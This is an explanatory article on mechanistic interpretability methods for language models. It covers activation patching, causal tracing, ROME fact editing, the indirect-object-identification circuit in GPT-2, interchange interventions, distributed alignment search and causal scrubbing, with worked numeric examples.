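# Activation Patching and State-Trajectory Analysis of Hidden Computation in Language Models

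## Hidden computation and how an intervention tests it

Activation patching is a technique for studying how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its internal values with values recorded on another input, and measure how the output changes. In state-trajectory analysis, they track the internal values from layer to layer without changing them. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms. Since about 2020, researchers have applied them to language models, where much of the computation that produces an answer never appears as text.

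That unwritten work is hidden computation, meaning intermediate results that a model computes and uses but does not write in its output. For example, a capable language model continues the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may first identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve its number of legs, or it may have learned a direct association between "legs", "webs" and "8" during training. The correct answer is consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires looking inside the model.

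### How a transformer processes text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer then refines in turn. The vector at a particular layer and token position is called an activation.

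Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, and uses those weights to mix information from them. It cannot use later positions, a restriction called causal masking. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

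Heads and MLP blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of describing the architecture. If h₀ is the stream entering a layer and h₁ the stream leaving it, then, setting aside a rescaling step,

h₁ = h₀ + Attn(h₀) + MLP(h₀ + Attn(h₀)).

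At any depth, the stream therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one contribution and keep the others.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model samples the next token from them. To generate another token, the model appends this one to the input and runs again.

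One run produces only one token, but it passes through many layers, which can carry out unwritten steps. A middle layer could add a vector representing "spider" to the stream, and a later layer could read that vector and add one that raises the logit of "8". The number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that long serial chains of reasoning in a transformer therefore have to pass through written text. A chain as short as the two steps in the spider question does not.

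### Reading an activation and changing it

The obvious way to look for "spider" is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They could collect activations from sentences that imply a spider, a sheep or a bee without naming it, and train the probe to predict which animal each sentence implies. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe correctly labels the activation from the running question "spider", then that activation contains information from which a classifier can decode the animal.

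The model may not use that information, although Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early probing work largely assumed it did. The probe is separate from the model, and Barez and colleagues describe several ways it can succeed even when the model doesn't use what it finds. The probe may have detected another feature that correlates with the property. Later layers may never read the property. A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the property itself, which is a real danger here because "webs" strongly suggests "spider", and the probe could learn to infer one from the other on its own.

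Researchers guard against overly flexible probes by training the same probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy on the two tasks. The gap can be small, as in a case cited by *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), where a probe scored 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on the control. Even a perfect probe with a perfect control does not show whether the network uses the information the probe recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the unit with the full sum affects the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the network returns 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error on every input. But changing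 that unit's value from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network first adds i and j and then adds k.

Trained models show the same gap. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers gave a Claude model Spanish passages with different tasks and used a method that reads words off activations. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task. They then replaced its vector with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Continuing the text requires information about the language, so the model must have used a representation other than the one the researchers had read and altered.

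Interventions can also give null results where probes are informative. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle images as well as text, and probes were informative in both. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction of the activation had a spatially selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In the image-understanding part of BAGEL, the corresponding effect was −7.3 points, which was statistically null, and intervening on sixteen directions was not selective either. The paper attributes this lack of selectivity to information being entangled with the model's general capacity rather than absent.

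One early remedy was to delete what the probe had found. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers take the direction w that a probe relies on and subtract the activation's component along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

They repeat this with new probes until no linear probe can recover the property, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. If the model's score drops much more than it does in the control, that is evidence that the model uses the property. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

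### Three runs and a score

Unlike amnesic probing, which deletes information, activation patching replaces it with information from the same model processing a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs, which could go as follows for the spider question.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the researcher saves its activations.
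2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that grows wool is", for which the right answer is "4".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the wool sentence again, but at one layer and one token position the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the clean run. Everything downstream of that point proceeds as usual from the altered value.

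The two sentences should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up, and should differ only in the feature under study. Both of these sentences are in English and ask for a number of legs, so patching between them can only reveal activations that respond to the difference between webs and wool. It would not reveal parts of the model that detect a question about legs, even though these may be essential to the answer.

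Researchers commonly measure the result with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Here, that is logit("8") − logit("4"). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Logit of "8" | Logit of "4" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (webs) | 14.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted (wool) | 11.0 | 12.0 | −1.0 |
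| Patched (wool, with one activation from webs) | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |

The patch moved the difference from −1.0 to 2.0, out of a possible move from −1.0 to 3.0. Normalised recovery expresses this as a fraction:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference at its corrupted-run value, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses the same formula. Barez and colleagues note that recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ.

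Logits suit this purpose better than probabilities because components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits are roughly additive. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 to one logit, which can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises "8" and "4" equally, such as a general tendency to produce a digit. However, the difference can grow without any increase in the right answer's logit. If the patch had left "8" at 11.0 and lowered "4" to 9.0, the logit difference would still have been 2.0 and the recovery 0.75. Checking the two logits separately exposes such cases.

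A single patch tests only one layer and position, so researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer and position, average over many sentence pairs, and plot the recoveries as a grid. The architecture fixes parts of this grid in advance. At every position before "spins", recovery is exactly 0, because the two sentences are identical up to there and causal masking prevents later words from affecting these positions. At the last position after the last layer, recovery is exactly 1, because the prediction depends on nothing else. If recovery is high at "webs" in the early layers and high at "is" in the late ones, attention heads somewhere in between have moved the decisive information from "webs" to "is".

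Low recovery at some point in the grid does not prove that the activation there is irrelevant. The clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context, or the information may be spread over several activations, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. High recovery is also ambiguous. An activation taken at "webs" might carry only the fact that the sentence mentions webs, or it might carry "spider" or already carry "8". Any of these could change the answer from "4" to "8", so a recovery of 0.75 would not by itself establish that the model represents "spider" as an intermediate step. Establishing that requires changing the animal while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, as the Anthropic researchers did when they replaced "spider" with "ant" and the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

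### Necessity and sufficiency

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that part of the model is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that supplying it alone produces the behaviour. Disrupting an activation in a clean run tests whether the part is necessary, meaning that removing it makes the behaviour disappear.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted input consists of random words. Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, so that output is sufficient. Restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Disrupting either one in the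 clean run destroys the answer, so both are necessary. The neuron's output is sufficient only because its saved value already reflects the head's work. Similarly, a high recovery at a middle layer in the spider question reflects everything the earlier layers did to produce the restored activation.

A component can also be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, usually because another component can produce the same effect. If two heads each carry "spider" to the end of the sentence, disrupting one may leave the answer at "8". Some heads take over a task only when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the original head looked much less important than it was.

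Barez and colleagues score a set of components on both properties. The necessity score is 1 minus the ratio of average performance with the set replaced to average performance with the model intact. If replacing the set cut an average logit difference from 3.0 to 0.6 (again invented numbers), its necessity would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. The sufficiency score is the share of performance that remains when the researcher replaces everything outside the set. This is a much harder test than restoring one activation, which lets every later layer compute as normal. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of randomly chosen sets of the same size, since replacing enough of any model will damage it. Researchers seldom find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient; the circuits they identify typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

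## Causal tracing and the first circuits, 2020 to 2022

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin (the mediator) from the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using attention heads and neurons (single numbers in an activation vector) as the mediators. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention, so Vig and colleagues could compute effects that a clinical trial can only estimate, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

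They studied gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured bias as y = p("he") / p("she"). In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y was about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and y rose to about 13.1. The total effect (TE) is the proportional change:

TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

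To divide up this effect, they chose a mediator z, such as one neuron at the profession word. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the result of changing the word while holding z at its "nurse" value. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the result of keeping the word and giving z its "man" value:

NDE = y(man, z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

NIE = y(nurse, z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues averaged each quantity over many prompts. Measuring the indirect effect amounts to activation patching with a ratio of probabilities as the score. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. GPT-2 is not linear, but this was approximately true for its attention heads.

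The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, patching about 4 per cent of the neurons produced as large an effect as patching all of them. For attention heads, the researchers used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and swapped the pronoun. Patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, but the effect of all 144 was a net total, since many of the other 134 heads reduced it.

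Effects measured one at a time can also predict the joint effect poorly. The individual effects of GPT-2 small's neurons summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap probably arises because the measure is based on ratios, which multiply. If each of a thousand neurons raised y by 0.5 per cent, their separate effects would sum to 5, but their joint effect would be about 146.

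### Tracing a fact

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used mediation analysis in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to investigate where a model stores facts. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle and the object is Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses the same clean, corrupted and patched runs as the spider example but needs only one sentence. To corrupt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. It obscures which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the clean activation at one token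 and one layer.

They defined the total effect as P(clean) − P(corrupted) and the indirect effect of an activation as P(patched) − P(corrupted), where P is the probability of the correct object. With noise, researchers don't need to find a matching sentence, but the resulting embeddings are unlike those of any real word. Later work showed that the choice of corruption can change the result.

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations had a large effect in two regions of the grid. One was at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer. The other was unexpected. It was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the first position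 at which the model has processed the whole name. Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

They then restored the outputs of only the MLP blocks or only attention. At the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. To check whether the fact depended on computation in the MLP blocks, they restored a clean activation at the subject but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so the clean information could not pass through them. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. An early activation at "Needle" therefore seems to help only because MLP blocks in the middle layers then process it.

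From this they proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

If the mechanism was right, changing the weights of one middle MLP block should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treated the block's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value vector v = Wk for each key vector k. The key stands for the subject and the value for what the model recalls about it. To obtain the new key k\*, they recorded the input to W at the last subject token and averaged it over texts with different random openings. To obtain the new value v\*, they searched for a vector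 that, as the block's output, made the model predict the new object. A penalty kept the model from changing what it predicted after "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the memory now returns the new fact. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that W normally receives. The formula uses C to change the values of those other keys as little as possible.

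An edit that only makes the model repeat a sentence would be a weak test of the mechanism, so they built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and with prompts about similar subjects. The table gives results for 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new, false object to the true one. The third shows how often it still preferred the correct object for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

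| GPT-2 XL | New fact, original wording | New fact, rephrased | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, still placed him in astronomy and astrophysics. The method changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not alter the model's completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

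Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. They took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

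### A circuit for choosing between two names

Causal tracing pointed to a region of the model but did not show how its parts worked together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output. The behaviour was indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

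Ordinary patching of an attention head mixes any direct effect the head has on the model's output with any indirect effect through later heads that read what it wrote. Wang and colleagues devised path patching, a five-step procedure, to separate the two. It measures the influence of one "sender" head on one "receiver", which can be an input to a later head or the final residual stream.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Save the activations from both.
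2. Prepare another run on the original sentence. Fix every attention head's output at its original value, except the sender's, which takes its value from the unrelated-names version.
3. Run the model with these values, recomputing the MLP blocks. The sender's change can now reach the receiver through the residual stream and the MLP blocks, but not through any other head.
4. Record the value that the receiver would take under this change.
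5. Run the original sentence once more, inserting only the recorded value at the receiver. Everything after the receiver computes as usual, and the drop in logit difference measures the importance of that path.

"Interpretability in the Wild" took the final residual stream as the first receiver and found the heads that wrote to it directly. It then made those heads the receivers in the next round, and continued backwards until it had identified 26 heads in seven classes.

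| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
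| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copied information to detect the repetition |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

Attention patterns and further patches supported these roles. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues passed names through each name mover head's weights as if the head attended fully to them. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

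They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. They patched in outputs from sentences that reversed one or both. Reversing the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position lowered it to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads therefore pass on mainly the position, which a probe for the word "John" could easily have missed.

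Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They disabled all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over the copying. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours spare capacity.

This made it harder to say when an explanation was finished, and the researchers set three tests, all of which use F(C), the average logit difference when only the circuit C is working normally. They replaced the output of each head outside C with its average on sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. They left the MLP blocks in place throughout.

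A circuit C is faithful if it performs like the whole model M, so the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The difference was 0.46, meaning the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score. But if a model contains two parallel mechanisms for the same task, a circuit with only one of them can still get a perfect result on this test.

Completeness guards against that. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should give similar results, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The explanation had therefore left out parts of the model that affect the task.

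Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, there should be some set K such that removing the head in addition to K changes the score. Every head passed this test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads shows why one test is not enough. It came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

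If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as the explanation claims, then repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses did raise the share of wrong choices, from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. The task remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small fails, on prompts that the model answered correctly 79.7 per cent of the time.

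### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues had treated successful edits as support for causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results and edit success agree for individual facts. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then applied ROME at nine different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a stronger tracing effect.

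Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised that to 94.8 per cent.

ROME alone may not be a fair test of tracing, because its scores varied too little across most layers. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variance. Much of the variance remained unexplained, and adding the tracing results explained at most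 3.2 points more. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing, but that task has little practical use.

The earlier match between tracing and editing was between averages. Middle layers have strong tracing effects on average, and edits there do well on average, but a fact that traces to layer 18 may be best edited at another layer. The traced layer can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link with Paris to layers 16, 12 and 20 using three different prompts. The agreement between tracing and editing also varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Some editing methods still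 rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, edits the seven consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect.

The tracing and editing results can both be true. Suppose that layers 14 to 18 add "Seattle" to the residual stream at "Needle". Restoring their output brings the answer back, so tracing correctly identifies them as carrying the fact. An edit at layer 6 can still succeed, even though the original fact was never there, by adding a vector for "Paris" to the same stream that is strong enough to outweigh what layers 14 to 18 contribute. Hase and colleagues put the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Causal tracing is still useful evidence about where information flows, including the role of the last subject token,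 where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues saw a problem with their own explanation. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so one would expect a vector added at the wrong depth to have a different meaning. Shone and Dunlap published evidence on this in November 2026 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap moved these outputs to other layers and found that each keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which would help explain why an edit can work at so many depths.

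They also found that models recall facts through several paths. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is consistent with facts being easy to edit. One strong addition to the stream may be enough to override a fact, whereas a researcher who tries to break it by switching neurons off has to deal with every path that can still supply the answer, much as Wang and colleagues did with the backup heads. An overridden fact may also still be in the weights. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

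## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network

Wang and colleagues first found the attention heads behind indirect object identification, then worked out what each one did. Researchers can also work in the opposite order. They write down an algorithm that would solve the task, use it to predict how the answer should change when one intermediate value changes, and check whether the network's answer changes as predicted. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher proposes what the computation is before looking for where it happens.

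### Predicting the result of a swap

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input, so the network's ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them.

The candidate algorithms make different predictions when a researcher copies a stored value from one run to another. For example, the "base" input (a, b and c) might be 1, 2 and 3, whose sum is 6, and the "source" input might be 4, 5 and 7. If some activation holds a + b, copying it from the source run into the base run should change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds b + c, the answer should be 1 + 12 = 13.

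This use of activation patching is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The table lists four tests of the hypothesis that an activation holds a + b. The last column shows how they apply to the small network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, whose first unit holds a + b but has an output weight of 0.

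| Base input | Normal output | Source input | a + b in source | Predicted output after swap | Actual output after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 4, 5, 7 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 1, 1, 8 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 6, 0, 5 | 11 | 2, 2, 6 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 4, 2, 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Only the last test succeeds, so the IIA is 0.25, even though a probe can read a + b from this unit without error. The base and source inputs in that test happen to have the same a + b, so the swap should leave the output unchanged, and it does. Because an irrelevant activation can score above zero by chance, an IIA means little without a baseline.

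The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out in general form (the journal version appeared in 2025). They treat the algorithm as a causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An alignment gives each variable its own group of activations and leaves the remaining activations unassigned. A function τ translates the activations in a group into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

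τ(network(x, i)) = algorithm(τ(x), τ(i)).

In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report IIA to measure how closely they meet it. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the network's accuracy on the task.

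Checking every case is possible only for very small problems. The standard example is hierarchical equality, where the input is four objects and the correct output is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand to solve this task in the obvious way, by computing the two equalities and comparing them, and verified that it passed every test.

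### Variables spread over several neurons

Early tests matched each variable with its own group of neurons, but a trained network may spread a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q". Each of its two inputs is 1 for true or 0 for false. Two hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if their values sum to more than 1.8.

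For the base input (0, 1), the hidden neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94. For the source input (1, 1), they have values 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron represented p, copying its value from the source should make p true, and since q is already true, the output should become "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network represents p and q separately, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

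Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. Let R be a rotation matrix (more generally, an orthogonal one) and m a list with a 1 for each rotated coordinate assigned to the variable and a 0 for every other. The patched activation is

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source],

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The method rotates both activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. To find R, it minimises

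Σ CE(network's output with h′, algorithm's predicted output)

over many base and source pairs. CE is cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives the predicted output a higher probability. The network's weights stay fixed and only R changes.

In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer for the algorithm that computes both equalities. The best alignment with individual neurons reached only 0.73, so a researcher who tested only individual neurons would have rejected an algorithm that the network closely follows.

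Geiger, Wu and colleagues also found a perfect score that supported a weaker claim than it seemed to. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in one word. For instance, "taxi" implies "car", so being in a taxi implies being in a car, but a negation reverses the direction. DAS found a subspace (a set of directions) that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. They then searched inside that subspace for a part that behaved like the first word alone, and found one with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore represented the two words separately. Swapping them also changes the relation, because later layers can work it out from the words. In the equality network, the same search inside the variable for "the first two match" scored about 0.50, which is chance, so that network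 had computed the relation itself.

### Four algorithms for one question

DAS still requires researchers to choose how many coordinates a variable occupies, and in a large model they cannot try every size. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size as well. It replaces the ones and zeros in m with a soft mask whose value for rotated coordinate k is

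m_k = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β).

The mask is close to 1 between the learned boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 outside them. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the edges until each coordinate is either included or excluded.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount fell within the range. The researchers proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

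- check whether the amount is above the lower bound, and leave the rest to the final step;
- check it against the lower and upper bounds separately, then combine the results;
- find the midpoint of the range and compare the amount's distance from it with half the range's width;
- store the whole range as one variable and compare the amount with it at the end.

A swap can distinguish an algorithm that checks the bounds from one that uses the midpoint. Suppose the base amount is $3.50, with a range of $1.30 to $8.55, and the source amount is $2.00, with a range of $4.00 to $9.00. In the source, "above the lower bound" is false, so moving that variable into the base should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Moving the midpoint instead should leave the answer at "yes", because $3.50 is $3.00 from the source's midpoint of $6.50, which is less than half the base range (about $3.63).

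Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the original questions correctly. The two algorithms that check bounds reached an IIA at or above that level. The midpoint and whole-range algorithms peaked at around 0.72, against a baseline of about 0.60 with a random rotation. The evidence favours the two algorithms that check bounds but does not distinguish between them. Both can describe the network correctly, because the first is a less detailed version of the second.

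These scores depend on a fitted map, and at each position the matrix R alone had 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues also reported the best of three training runs. A rotation fitted to produce the predicted answers might produce them for the wrong reason, such as by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

### Resampling what should make no difference

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, makes changes that should preserve the network's answer, whereas an interchange intervention usually makes one that should alter it. If an activation encodes only a + b, then replacing it with the activation from any other input with the same a + b should not change the answer. For the input 1, 2, 3, the replacement could come from 0, 3, 9, where a + b is also 3.

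The researcher replaces activations throughout the network at once, working back from the output. Each part included in the hypothesis receives an activation from a randomly chosen input that has the same value for the relevant variable. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can each receive an activation from any input. The score is how much of the original performance remains.

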